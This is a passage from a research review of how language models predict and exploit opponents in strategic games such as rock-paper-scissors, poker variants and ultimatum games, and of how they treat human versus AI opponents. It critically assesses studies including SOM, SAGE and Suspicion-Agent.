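GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt earned about as much as people, but none of the three did much better than guessing by coin flip. Over 150 rounds, people made about seven more right choices than coin flips would give, GPT-5 five more and GPT-4.1 eight more. The employer also adapts and makes some of its choices at random, which limits what anyone can earn.

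With the ordinary prompt, the other models did far worse than they would have by flipping a coin. DeepSeek shirked in almost every round, so the employer learned to inspect and DeepSeek kept losing. Asking the models to predict the employer's move raised every model's payoff, even though many of the predictions were poor. GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance, and Gemini significantly worse. Much of the benefit for DeepSeek and Gemini therefore probably came from varying their moves, which made them harder to exploit.

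Each label in the last column names the best of several formulas, which can still describe a player badly. Sohail and colleagues therefore had each winning formula play the game and compared the result with the original player's. The formula fitted to DeepSeek's ordinary play, reward learning, worked in 66% of rounds, whereas DeepSeek worked in 1%. That label is clearly wrong for a model that barely changed its move. For GPT-5, influence play reproduced the payoff and the share of rounds worked, but it switched between the two options in 43% of rounds, compared with GPT-5's 53%.

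With the prediction prompt, the formula with the deepest reasoning about the employer best fitted Gemini's choices, yet Gemini earned less than it would have by flipping a coin. A good fit to influence play means that a player's choices vary with both players' past moves roughly as the formula says, but not that the player understands its opponent well.

### Opponents that reason more deeply

In the second game, rock-paper-scissors, a win added one point and a loss subtracted one. The researchers varied how deeply the algorithm reasoned, using levels as in level-k reasoning. A level-0 algorithm tends to repeat its own frequent moves, and each higher level adds a step of reasoning. If a level-2 algorithm has mostly played rock, for example, it predicts that its opponent will counter with paper, so it plays scissors. The winning reply is rock, which takes one more step of reasoning than the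 algorithm used.

GPT-5 earned more than people against all three algorithms, and its lead grew with the algorithm's reasoning level. For each extra level, people's average score fell by 0.032 points per round, while GPT-5's rose by 0.057. Over a 40-round game, GPT-5's lead would therefore be about seven points larger against the level-2 algorithm than against the level-0 algorithm. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.233 points per round for each extra level, or by 0.116 with the prediction prompt.

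The researchers also used a cognitive model to infer from each player's choices which level the player thought the algorithm was using. By the end of a game, the beliefs inferred for GPT-5 were more accurate than those inferred for people at every level. This comparison included only players whose choices suggested the deepest level of reasoning in the cognitive model (174 of 188 for GPT-5 and 80 of 184 for people).

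These inferred beliefs did not reliably predict success. Among both people and GPT-5 agents, players who more often adapted correctly to the algorithm's level did not score significantly higher. GPT-5 also had a memory advantage, because its prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds.

### Deeper reasoning or better pattern detection?

GPT-5 might have beaten the deeper algorithms without reasoning about what they predicted. An algorithm that follows fixed rules can move in regular patterns, and a player can exploit those patterns by keeping good records of past moves.

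Suppose an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors in that order. Counting how often the opponent plays each move doesn't help predict the next one, because each comes up a third of the time. But a player who records which move follows which can predict every round without any idea of what the opponent believes.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people played against 15 programs of varying complexity, for 300 rounds each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than the 411 people in an earlier experiment, mainly because the models found the programs' patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b got worse as the game went on, and no player could exploit the most complex fixed-pattern program.

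The researchers searched for short programs that predict each player's next move, rather than writing their own cognitive models. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly writes and revises programs. The program for people kept a simple count of the opponent's moves. The programs for the two Gemini models also recorded which move followed which, in a table of nine numbers, and the program for GPT-5.1 used a table of 27.

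None of the programs included reasoning about what the opponent expected, so Wang and colleagues class all the players, human and machine, as level 1. This supports the simpler explanation of GPT-5's success, although GPT-5.1 is a different version and faced different opponents. The researchers treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose. A program can predict a model's moves well even if the model chooses them in another way.

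The results also show that models have improved quickly at this game. Wang and colleagues contrast these results with a 2024 study of ten-round games, in which GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people.

### Watching a game without playing it

Researchers can ask a model for its view of a player instead of inferring that view from the model's own moves. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) showed three models a game of rock-paper-scissors between two programs and asked which strategy each program was using. The models chose from a list of 19 strategies and could see up to 50 past rounds. The table shows how often the models named both strategies correctly.

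| Players in the game | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mixes its moves at random, the other always plays the same move | 57.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Both mix their moves at random | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| One mixes its moves at random, the other reacts to its opponent | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

Some of these errors are understandable because certain strategies on the list differ by only about eight percentage points in how often they use a move. Chance alone can shift a move's frequency over 50 rounds by nearly that much, so even an ideal statistical method would sometimes pick the wrong strategy. But GPT-4o-mini also made errors in reasoning. In one explanation, it identified a player's preference for paper but matched it to the rock-biased strategy.

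The last row matters most for opponent modelling. A player who reacts to its opponent can look random to an observer who counts each player's moves separately. The observer has to compare each move with the other player's earlier moves. In its explanations, o3 typically counted moves and matched the totals to the list, which works for a strategy that mixes moves at fixed rates but not for one that reacts to the opponent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better.

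A model can also show that it understands a strategy by playing it, and it could pass a test of this but fail to name the strategy, or vice versa. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) describes a test of both abilities, in which a model infers both players' hidden strategies from a record of play and then has to continue the game as those players would.

### What poker agents write about each other

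Researchers can read the notes that some agents keep on their opponents. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played 20 sessions of Texas Hold'em, each 100 hands long. The agents could save notes between hands in half of the sessions. Half of the sessions with notes and half of those without included advice on poker strategy.

The researchers scored the agents' models of their opponents from 0 to 5. A level 0 model contains nothing about a particular opponent, a level 3 model makes a conditional prediction (such as that a player who checks after betting is probably weak), and a level 5 model describes what the opponent thinks of the agent. Agents with memory reached at least level 3 in nearly every session, but those without it never rose above level 0. Poker advice made little difference to the scores.

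Lin and Hou conclude that memory is both necessary and sufficient for opponent models to emerge. This conclusion is much too strong given how the agents were scored. Claude Sonnet 4 assigned the levels by reading the agents' memory notes, but the researchers did not let the agents without memory write any files. Those agents had no notes to score, so they were almost certain to get a zero whatever they had worked out during play. The prompt for the agents without poker advice also included an instruction to track their opponents, so the notes were at least partly prompted.

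The agents' play is better evidence that the notes had an effect. Agents with memory followed a standard chart of opening decisions 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those without, which is consistent with adjusting to particular opponents. It is unclear whether the adjustments helped, because everyone at a table had the same kind of memory.

The notes were not very accurate. When the researchers compared 56 descriptions of opponents with how those opponents had played, 55.4% pointed in the right direction, which is not significantly better than guessing. Stronger descriptions tended to be about players who deviated more from the average, though. The opponents were all copies of one model, so there may have been few differences to find.

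### Separating payoff, forecast and belief

A description of a poker player's intentions is hard to judge because the true intentions are unknown. Xie, Zhao and Wilson solved this problem by using opponents that follow known rules. In their game of hide-and-seek, two players each choose one of two places. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider gets the reverse.

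Several of the opponents keep an explicit estimate of how likely the model is to choose each place, and act on that estimate. In every round, the researchers can therefore separately score the model's payoff, its prediction of the opponent's action, and its report of the opponent's estimate.

They measure forecast error as the average squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. Suppose the opponent hides on the left with probability 0.9. One seeker forecasts 0.9 and another 0.55. Both look left, and both earn 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average. But the first seeker's squared error is zero, while the second's is 0.35² = 0.1225, not much better than the 0.16 for always answering 0.5.

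Small forecasting errors can also lose points. In a game with two options, the payoff depends only on whether the forecast is on the correct side of one half. If the true probability is 0.55 and a seeker forecasts 0.45, the squared error is only 0.01, but the seeker looks in the less likely place.

Training can improve payoffs without producing good forecasts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of the best move. Against an opponent that models how other players learn, its average score as seeker rose from −13.5 to 2.3 points per 50-round game. A second version, also trained to state the opponent's strategy and next move, scored higher after training too. But the probabilities it gave for the opponent's next move and for the opponent's belief both had larger errors than a constant guess.

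Training directly on the opponent's probabilities worked better, as long as the model had enough information. The average squared error was 0.012 when the model was given a description of the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 on the same decisions without one. Leaving the description out of half of the later training examples reduced the model's error on decisions without a description by about a third, so the weakness came partly from the training examples.

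### GPT-5.4 with and without the right beliefs

To test a stronger model, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 records of past games and asked about the next round. In these fixed-history tests, the model's answer can't affect what happens next, so the model gets the same evidence with every version of the prompt, which isn't true of live games.

GPT-5.4 could do the necessary calculations. When it had the opponent's exact rules and carried its own results forward from round to round, its forecasts were within 0.001 of the true probability in 52 of 54 decisions.

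Without the rules, GPT-5.4 did much worse. Over 216 decisions, its reports of the opponent's belief had an average squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a constant guess of 0.5. This means GPT-5.4 was typically off by about 16 percentage points and the constant guess by 11. Asking GPT-5.4 to report the belief also did not clearly improve its forecast of the opponent's move. The forecast's average error was 0.059 with the report and 0.064 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

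The constant guess of 50% is hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs stayed fairly close to that value. Suppose an opponent thinks there is a 55% chance that the model will go left. A report of 75% is on the correct side of 50%, but its squared error is 0.04, compared with 0.0025 for the constant guess. GPT-5.4 may therefore have detected some real tendencies but overestimated their strength.

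The histories contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted from them. A separate predictor that saw the same moves had a forecast error of only 0.019, although it had been trained on this kind of opponent.

In one test, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 either its own earlier report of the opponent's belief or the opponent's true belief, then asked it to make a forecast and choose a move. It chose the best move in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%) with its own report and in 52 of 54 (96.3%) with the true belief. The true belief also reduced its forecast error from 0.043 to 0.015. Beliefs taken from other games did not help in the same way, so the improvement came from having the correct belief.

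GPT-5.4 can evidently use a correct belief about its opponent, but in this game it is very easy to work out the right move from that belief. If the seeker expects the model to go left, the seeker will go left, so the model should hide on the right. The experiment shows that finding the correct belief is harder than acting on it in this game. It provides little evidence of how well GPT-5.4 would use a correct belief in a negotiation, where the right response is much less obvious.

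### Do the two main studies disagree?

GPT-5 seemed to track its opponents better than people do, but the later GPT-5.4 seemed unable to describe its opponents' beliefs. Both findings could easily be true because the studies differ in many ways.

| | GPT-5 study | GPT-5.4 study |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Inspection game and rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
| Reasoning effort | Medium | None in live games, medium in fixed-history tests |
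| Evidence available | The last ten rounds | One to nine rounds in the main fixed-history tests |
| Source of the beliefs | The researchers infer them from choices | The model reports them |
| Comparison | People | True values and a constant guess |

The last two rows probably explain most of the apparent conflict. Sohail and colleagues compared GPT-5 with people, who may also be poor at stating an opponent's beliefs as probabilities. Nobody tested people on the hide-and-seek questions, so GPT-5.4 could do worse than a constant guess would and still do better than a person.

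The two games also tested different beliefs. In rock-paper-scissors, the researchers inferred which of three levels a player thought the algorithm was using. In hide-and-seek, the model had to state the exact probability that the opponent assigned to its next move. A rough idea of the opponent is enough for the first task and for a good payoff, but not for stating an exact probability.

A model may also have worked out more than its answers to direct questions show. Sobotka and colleagues tested three open models on five hidden facts. For four of the facts, including the opponent's strategy, readouts of the models' internal activity were more accurate than their answers. But the internal estimates gave too much weight to the first and latest rounds, and over long games they drifted away from what probability theory prescribes. GPT-5.4 might also have had better information than it reported,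 but outside researchers can't check because its internal activity is not public.

Reasoning effort could matter too. GPT-5.4 never played hide-and-seek live with reasoning on, so its live results are not comparable with GPT-5's. But more effort did not help the small reasoning model gpt-oss-20b when it played as hider against the opponent that models how others learn. It chose correctly in 48.4% of rounds at low effort, 47.0% at medium and 47.7% at high.

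A test that could settle the question would have one model play at one effort setting against opponents whose beliefs are known. In every round, researchers would record its move, then ask it to make a forecast and report its beliefs in separate copies of the conversation, so that the questions could not change its play. People would play the same games and answer the same questions. The researchers could then check whether the beliefs they inferred from a player's choices matched those the player reported, and whether either matched the truth.

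The opponents would also have to be hard to predict from a simple record of their past moves, as Xie, Zhao and Wilson recommend. Suppose two hiders have each chosen the left in seven of the last ten rounds, one because it prefers the left and the other because it has noticed that the seeker usually looks right. If the seeker then looks left several times in a row, the first hider will keep choosing the left, while the second will start to move right. A seeker that only counts moves would forecast the same thing for both hiders, but one that tracks what its opponent believes would expect only the second to change.

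## What does giving an agent an explicit opponent model add?

An explicit opponent model usually helps a language model win more, at least in small games against opponents with steady habits. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from knowing the opponent, because these agents also get other help, such as extra reasoning steps or advice from game theory. A wrong opponent model can make an agent do much worse, and there is little good evidence that opponent models make agents play more like humans.

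With social chain-of-thought, a model makes a new prediction every round. The agents in this section instead keep a description of the opponent and revise it as they play.

### Scoring hypotheses by their predictions

Most of these designs are variations on one procedure. The agent records the opponent's moves and proposes hypotheses about the opponent's strategy. It then scores each hypothesis by how well it predicts the opponent's moves, keeps the best ones and plays the best response to them.

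Suppose a poker player wants to know whether an opponent is cautious or stubborn, and starts with even odds. When the player raises the bet, a cautious opponent folds (gives up the hand) 80% of the time and a stubborn one 40%. Otherwise, the opponent calls (matches the bet). A fold is twice as likely from a cautious opponent, so each fold doubles the odds on "cautious". A call is a third as likely from a cautious opponent (20% against 60%), so each call divides those odds by three.

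| Observed move | Odds, cautious to stubborn | Probability of cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Fold | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Call | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| Fold | 8 to 3 | 73% |
| Fold | 16 to 3 | 84% |

Suppose that a bluff, a raise with a weak hand, wins 4 chips if the opponent folds and loses 4 if the opponent calls. Bluffing earns 2.4 chips on average against a cautious opponent and loses 0.8 against a stubborn one. If the odds are 16 to 3 that the opponent is cautious rather than stubborn, bluffing earns about 1.9 chips on average, so the player should bluff.

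The odds will favour one of the two hypotheses even if both are wrong. Language models are attractive here because they can propose hypotheses that no programmer listed in advance.

### Suspicion-Agent and Hypothetical Minds

*Suspicion-Agent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 an opponent model for Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player holds one card, and a third card lies face up on the table. A player whose card matches the face-up card wins. If neither matches, the higher card wins.

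After each game, GPT-4 reviews the record and describes how the opponent tends to play each card. In the next game, it uses that description to estimate which card the opponent holds. It then lists several plans, predicts the opponent's reply to each, and picks the one it estimates is most likely to win. Guo and colleagues call this first-order theory of mind. In the second-order version, GPT-4 also describes how its own play looks to the opponent, who sees its bets but not its card.

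Over 100 games against each opponent, the second-order agent, which has an explicit opponent model, won 142, 45 and 24 chips from three programs that had learned the game through training. CFR+, a program that plays close to the Nash equilibrium, won only 21, 8 and 15 chips from the same three programs. The second-order agent therefore won almost five times as many chips from them in total, but it lost 22 chips when it played against CFR+.

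The smaller margins could be luck, since up to 14 chips can change hands in a single game. To even out the cards, the researchers also ran the same 50 deals twice with the seats swapped. In those games, the agent lost 15 chips to CFR+ and won 47 from DMC, compared with 24 from DMC before.

Guo and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the agent. The agent lost 72 chips to DMC without theory of mind and 26 with only first-order theory of mind. The first-order agent often folded when the opponent raised, although DMC frequently raises with its weakest card. The second-order agent raised most often and bluffed its opponents into folding.

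The agent saw the opponent's card after every game, which gave it a large advantage in these tests. Each game took several minutes and cost nearly a dollar. GPT-3.5 lost 55 chips on average with the same design.

Hypothetical Minds, which Logan Cross and colleagues introduced in 2024, is closer to the full procedure. It repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines hypotheses about the other players. This can take a lot of text. In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured about 544,000 tokens (the word-sized pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for one short game of liar's dice, and 94% of them were records of past play.

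### SOM: a diagram of the opponent's decision

*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates building the opponent model from using it. It represents the opponent's decision as a structural causal model. This is a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which others, and a rule for working out each variable from those that point to it.

SOM builds the diagram as follows:

1. At the start, an arrow runs from everything the agent can observe straight to the opponent's move.
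2. After each move, GPT-4o writes a short reflection on why the opponent might have made it.
3. A second prompt turns the reflection into a chain, such as "last round's average" → "opponent's estimate of the current average" → "move".
4. GPT-4o checks whether the middle step is already in the diagram. If so, its count goes up by one. If not, SOM adds it.
5. SOM keeps only the two middle steps with the highest counts.

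To predict the opponent's next move, SOM follows the arrows. At each step, GPT-4o infers a value from the values before it, using similar past inferences as examples. SOM stores an inference as an example only if it led to a correct prediction.

Unlike the scores in the poker example, the counts only track how often GPT-4o proposes a middle step, so a step can be kept even if it doesn't improve the predictions. The stored examples do depend on correct predictions, but a correct prediction can come from faulty reasoning. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows represent patterns in observed play, not verified causes.

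The SOM experiments used GPT-4o in three games. The first is a version of the beauty contest in which five players each choose a number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 80% of the average wins. The second is an auction in which players bid for the water they need to survive. In the third, players try to work out from one another's descriptions who was given a different word.

Every method had five practice games first. In the number game, agents using SOM won 53% of rounds on average across seven kinds of opponent, compared with 45% for the best alternative, K-level reasoning, and 8% for GPT-4o without any special method. K-level reasoning has the model simulate the other players' thinking without building a diagram. In the auction, agents using SOM survived 7.8 of a possible 10 rounds, compared with 7.1 for K-level reasoning. Agents using SOM also won the word game more often than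 those using the other methods.

The researchers then added SOM's parts one at a time in the number game, against GPT-4o players that reasoned step by step. The error is the average gap between the predicted and actual numbers, as a percentage of the actual number.

| Version | Prediction error | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With arrows straight from observations to the move | 30.4% | 19% |
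| With middle steps | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rarely proposed steps removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With stored examples (full SOM) | 25.3% | 61% |

Better prediction doesn't fully explain the wins. The first diagram cut the prediction error by 12.6 percentage points and raised the share of rounds won by 15 points. The middle steps cut the error by 3.3 points but raised the share won by 32. They may have helped GPT-4o choose its own number as well as predict the others'. The last two gains are small enough to be due to chance, because a test like this has only about 50 rounds. K-level reasoning won 54% against the same opponents, so the full system's advantage over a method without a diagram is also uncertain.

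SOM used about 97,000 tokens per number game while it was building the diagram and 36,000 once the diagram was fixed. K-level reasoning used 25,000, and GPT-4o alone used 4,400.

A finished diagram can also help a weaker model. When Llama 3 8B received the diagram and examples that GPT-4o had built for an opponent, its share of rounds won rose from 7% to 31%. Some of that gain may come from having orderly steps to follow, even if they don't describe the opponent. Giving Llama a diagram of a different opponent would show how much of the gain depends on knowledge of this one.

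### How an opponent can exploit a wrong model

An opponent model is a liability when the opponent changes or sets out to mislead. In the poker example, the player is bluffing because it puts the odds that the opponent is cautious at 16 to 3. Suppose the opponent notices this and stops folding. The odds fall to 16 to 9 after one call and 16 to 27 after two, but bluffing still looks profitable on average. The player doesn't calculate that it should stop until after a third call, when it has lost 12 chips. An opponent could plan this from the start by folding a few times when little is at stake.

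The simpler versions of Suspicion-Agent make the opposite mistake. An agent that takes every raise as a sign of a strong hand will fold to anyone who bluffs. Guo and colleagues warn that the second-order agent bluffs so often that it could also lose heavily to an opponent that recognised the pattern.

Equilibrium play avoids this risk in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average whatever the opponent does, but also gains nothing from the opponent's bad habits.

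Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who always plays paper earns an average of 0.25 points per round, but loses a full point per round if the opponent notices and switches to scissors. A player who plays paper in half the rounds and at random in the rest earns an average of 0.125 points per round and can lose at most an average of half a point per round.

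With or without this mixing, exploitation is worth trying only if the chance that the opponent has caught on is below 20%. Mixing limits the damage if the player misjudges that chance, and it makes the bias in the player's moves smaller and so harder for the opponent to notice.

### SAGE: starting from safe play

SAGE starts from equilibrium play and departs from it when the opponent model gives it reason to. Chen and colleagues ran it on DeepSeek v4 flash with extended reasoning off. They had found that a model reasoning freely about Leduc Hold'em could estimate the probability of an opponent's move at anywhere from 10% to 90% in the same situation.

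The agent gets three kinds of help:

- A program works out a near-equilibrium strategy before play begins, and the prompt states its advice, such as "check 92.4%, bet 7.6%". To check is to pass without betting.
- A second program estimates how likely the opponent is to have each of several known styles. For poker there are six, including the "Nit", who folds too often, and the "Maniac", who bets and bluffs too much.
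- The model looks back at up to three similar past situations and suggests possibilities it may have overlooked. It discards any that don't fit the current opponent.

The style estimate combines two beliefs:

belief = 0.85 × (belief from all past games) + 0.15 × (belief from the last ten games)

If a style is 80% likely based on the full record and 20% likely based on the last ten games, the combined belief is 71%. In Goofspiel, where players bid cards for prizes, the program scores each style by how well it predicts the opponent's bids, much as in the poker example.

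The model itself determines how far to depart from the equilibrium advice, and it can do so on very little evidence. In one hand that Chen and colleagues present as a success, SAGE held a jack with a king on the table, and the advice was to check 99.3% of the time. SAGE bluffed because the opponent's most likely style was the Nit, and the bluff worked. But the estimate hardly justified bluffing, since it gave the Nit a probability of 17.6%, and an even split across the six styles would give each one 16.7%.

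The next table shows average winnings per game against six styles of opponent.

| Agent | Leduc Hold'em | Liar's dice | Goofspiel | Tokens per game of liar's dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.44 | 3,265 |
| DeepSeek with equilibrium advice | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.41 | 6,251 |
| DeepSeek with opponent beliefs | 0.93 | 0.20 | 2.05 | 9,201 |
| Equilibrium program without a language model | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.08 | – |
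| Suspicion-Agent | 0.72 | 0.22 | 2.25 | 122,853 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 0.82 | 0.47 | 2.84 | 543,649 |
| SAGE | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.74 | 10,837 |

(The liar's dice figure for Suspicion-Agent looks too low. It won 72.7% of its games, which should give about 0.45 if each game is worth one point.)

SAGE did about as well as Hypothetical Minds in liar's dice and Goofspiel while using a small fraction of the tokens. The token count excludes computing the equilibrium, which is feasible for these tiny games but not for something like an open-ended negotiation.

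The value of the opponent model depended on the game. Removing it from SAGE lowered the agent's score by 0.97 points per game in Goofspiel, but by only 0.13 in Leduc Hold'em and 0.06 in liar's dice. Removing the equilibrium advice, which doesn't depend on the opponent, lowered the score by 0.33, 0.31 and 0.22 respectively, so this advice mattered more than the opponent model in Leduc Hold'em and liar's dice. Removing the overlooked possibilities lowered the score by 0.27 points in Goofspiel and by less than 0.1 in the other two games.

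These tests favoured SAGE, because the opponents played the styles its program was built to recognise. It did less well in Leduc Hold'em, where it beat only five of ten other agents. Its worst result was a loss of almost 3 chips per game to DeepSeek given only equilibrium advice, an opponent SAGE had consistently classified as a Maniac. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the misreading caused the loss, but calling and trapping a supposed bluffer loses a lot of chips if the opponent really has good cards.

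Misclassifying an opponent does less harm when the wrong label leads to the same move as the right one. SAGE often misclassified Maniacs as another aggressive style and still won a lot from them. In liar's dice, it misclassified a conservative opponent as random and earned less as a result.

Luck also affects the poker results. SAGE won 0.5 chips per game from the equilibrium program over 60 games, although in the long run no player should beat that program by more than about 0.01. Its lead of 0.36 chips over DeepSeek alone comes from six times as many games but could still be partly luck. The improvement in liar's dice is more convincing, since SAGE won 75% of games and DeepSeek alone won 61%.

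Chen and colleagues also had opponents change style halfway through 40 games. SAGE finished ahead of the equilibrium program in Leduc Hold'em (23 chips to 10) and Goofspiel (298 points to 107), but behind it in liar's dice (34 to 42). A version of SAGE that did not give extra weight to recent games did worse than the full version in all three. The equilibrium program has no opponent model that a change of style could make outdated.

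### Does thinking about the other player make play more human?

An agent can win more without playing more like a person. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) studied how humanlike agents' play is, using 2,700 ultimatum games between copies of six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The players had up to five rounds to agree on how to split $10 and got nothing if they failed.

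The researchers told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. Players then answered directly, reasoned step by step, or wrote out beliefs, desires and intentions. These could be their own (called zero-order theory of mind in the study), the other player's (first-order) or both.

This study's standard for human behavior is a set of rules that the researchers derived from earlier experiments. A greedy proposer should ask for at least 70% of the money, a fair one for half and a selfless one for at most 30%. Nobody tested people with the same instructions, so a good score means that a model fits the researchers' idea of a greedy or selfless person.

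By this standard, opening offers were about 16 cents closer to the norm when agents thought about the other player than when they reasoned step by step. Offers were also 14 cents closer when agents answered with no reasoning, so theory of mind added almost nothing to a direct answer. The benefit was larger for responders. When they considered both players' states of mind, the offers they accepted were 25 cents closer to the norm than with step-by-step reasoning and 51 cents closer than with no reasoning. None of the theory-of-mind prompts significantly improved their rejections over step-by-step reasoning.

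Yadav and colleagues have only weak support for their conclusion that theory of mind makes play more human. The 2,700 games are not independent, because many share a model and a set of instructions. When the researchers accounted for this, most of the effects of the reasoning method did not hold up, while the effects of the assigned character mostly did.

In October 2026, the researchers also corrected their analysis of strategies. The original version reported that greedy proposers came closer to human norms when they departed from a greedy strategy, but that result came partly from comparisons with strategies no greedy agent had used. In the corrected analysis, greedy proposers chose a greedy opening in 896 of 899 games but ended up with only 60% to 64% of the money on average.

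Yadav and colleagues suggest that training to be cooperative limits the models, and they found a similar pattern in small tests of newer ones. Bargaining could also explain it. When Claude Opus 4.8 played a greedy proposer against a fair or greedy responder, it settled for an even split, usually in the fifth and last round. Its opening demands met the greedy norm, so it seems to have conceded only when it would otherwise have received nothing. Against a selfless responder, it kept about 90%.

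In the same tests, theory of mind sometimes left the proposer with less money. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a greedy proposer against a selfless responder, kept $8.50 on average when both players answered directly and $5.50 when both considered each other's states of mind. Each average comes from only ten games, and both players always got the same kind of prompt, so the results can't show whether the proposer became more generous or the responder bargained harder.

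## Do they treat people and AI systems differently, and can one model stand in for another?

Many language models play differently when told that the other player is an AI system, but the direction of the change depends on the game, the model and the wording. Most early models sent more money to people than to AI agents. Many newer ones expect AI opponents to think further ahead than human ones. Results from one model generalize fairly well to another in some competitive games, but poorly in cooperative ones. Very few studies have directly tested whether one model can predict another's choices in a game.

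In their trust game, Xie and colleagues varied only whether they described the trustee as a human or an LLM agent. Most of the models they tested, which date from 2022 and 2023, sent more money to the human. The 33-billion-parameter Vicuna sent $0.40 more than usual to a human and $0.84 less than usual to an agent.

There are at least two possible reasons for this, and we can't tell from the amount sent which applies. A model might expect an agent to return less, or it might see little point in giving money to a program.

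People also seem to trust and cooperate less when they know that their opponent is an LLM. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports this result from an experiment with 3,552 participants who played the trust game, the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma.

### Playing against one's own name

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) compared an unnamed AI opponent with one that had the model's own name. In its public goods game, two players each received 10 points in each of 20 rounds and could put some or all of them into a shared pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed returned only 0.8 points to the contributor. Each player earned 16 points per round if both contributed everything and 10 if both contributed nothing.

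The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or by the model's own name. In the first two experiments the name was false, because GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3 235B. The researchers also told each model to prioritise collective welfare, to prioritise its own payoff, or neither. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when the prompt used its own name rather than "another AI agent", in games where both players had the same instruction.

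| Model | Collective welfare, first experiment | Collective welfare, second | Own payoff, first | Own payoff, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

The selfish players in the first experiment may have contributed more for strategic reasons. A player who expects a copy of itself to make the same choice should contribute, because each player earns 16 points if both contribute and 10 if neither does. This doesn't explain why models told to prioritise collective welfare contributed less. Long and Teplica suggest that those models may have been wary of defection.

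For the second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for reasons. Across all combinations of instructions, the average size of the difference fell by more than three quarters, from 1.8 points to 0.4, though they describe the effect as slightly weaker.

The repeated reminders may have caused much of the original effect. Claude Sonnet 4's output sometimes included comments on the reminders when they contained its name, and in one game it included a complaint about a "SEVENTH reminder".

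In the third experiment, four copies of the same model actually played each other. When told to prioritise collective welfare, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more if it saw its own name, the opposite of its earlier response. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. A model's own name can affect its play, but these experiments don't support a general rule that models favour or distrust themselves. They also had no human opponents, so they don't show how models treat people.

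### How rational do models expect other models to be?

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the beauty contest with a target of two thirds of the average. Each model played 50 times against humans, 50 times against "other AI models" and 50 times against "AI models like you". The table gives the median guesses of five of the models.

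| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against AI models like itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kim classifies 21 of the 28 models as clearly distinguishing people from AI. Twelve of them, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a median guess of 0, the equilibrium, against AI opponents.

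Kim calls this ability to distinguish opponents "self-awareness", which seems much too strong. To guess 20 against people and 0 against machines, a model only needs to predict that machines will play the textbook solution, which doesn't require any view of itself.

Comparing guesses against "other AI models" with guesses against "AI models like you" is a better test of self-modelling, and it showed only a small effect. Only nine of the 21 models had a lower median guess against models like themselves, and the medians fell by 1.15 points on average. The other twelve already had a median of 0, which could not fall, although the average guess of eleven of them did fall slightly. A model might also take "like you" to mean "as capable as you", and so guess lower without considering how it would play itself.

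Whether 0 is a good guess depends on which AI models are playing. If all 28 had played each other, their average guess against AI opponents would have been about 8.6, making the target about 5.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's median guess of 5 would have been much closer than 0. If only the twelve models with a median of 0 had played, the target would have been about 1, and 0 would have been a very good guess. Those twelve therefore predicted the guesses of models like themselves well, but their predictions were too low for AI models in general.

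They also slightly overestimated people. The 21 models typically guessed 20, somewhat below the target of about 25 that human guesses produce.

People expect both rationality and cooperation from language models, according to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. The study of 3,552 people found lower trust, which is hard to reconcile with an expectation of cooperation, so people's view of AI opponents may also depend on the game.

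### Training a model to distrust people

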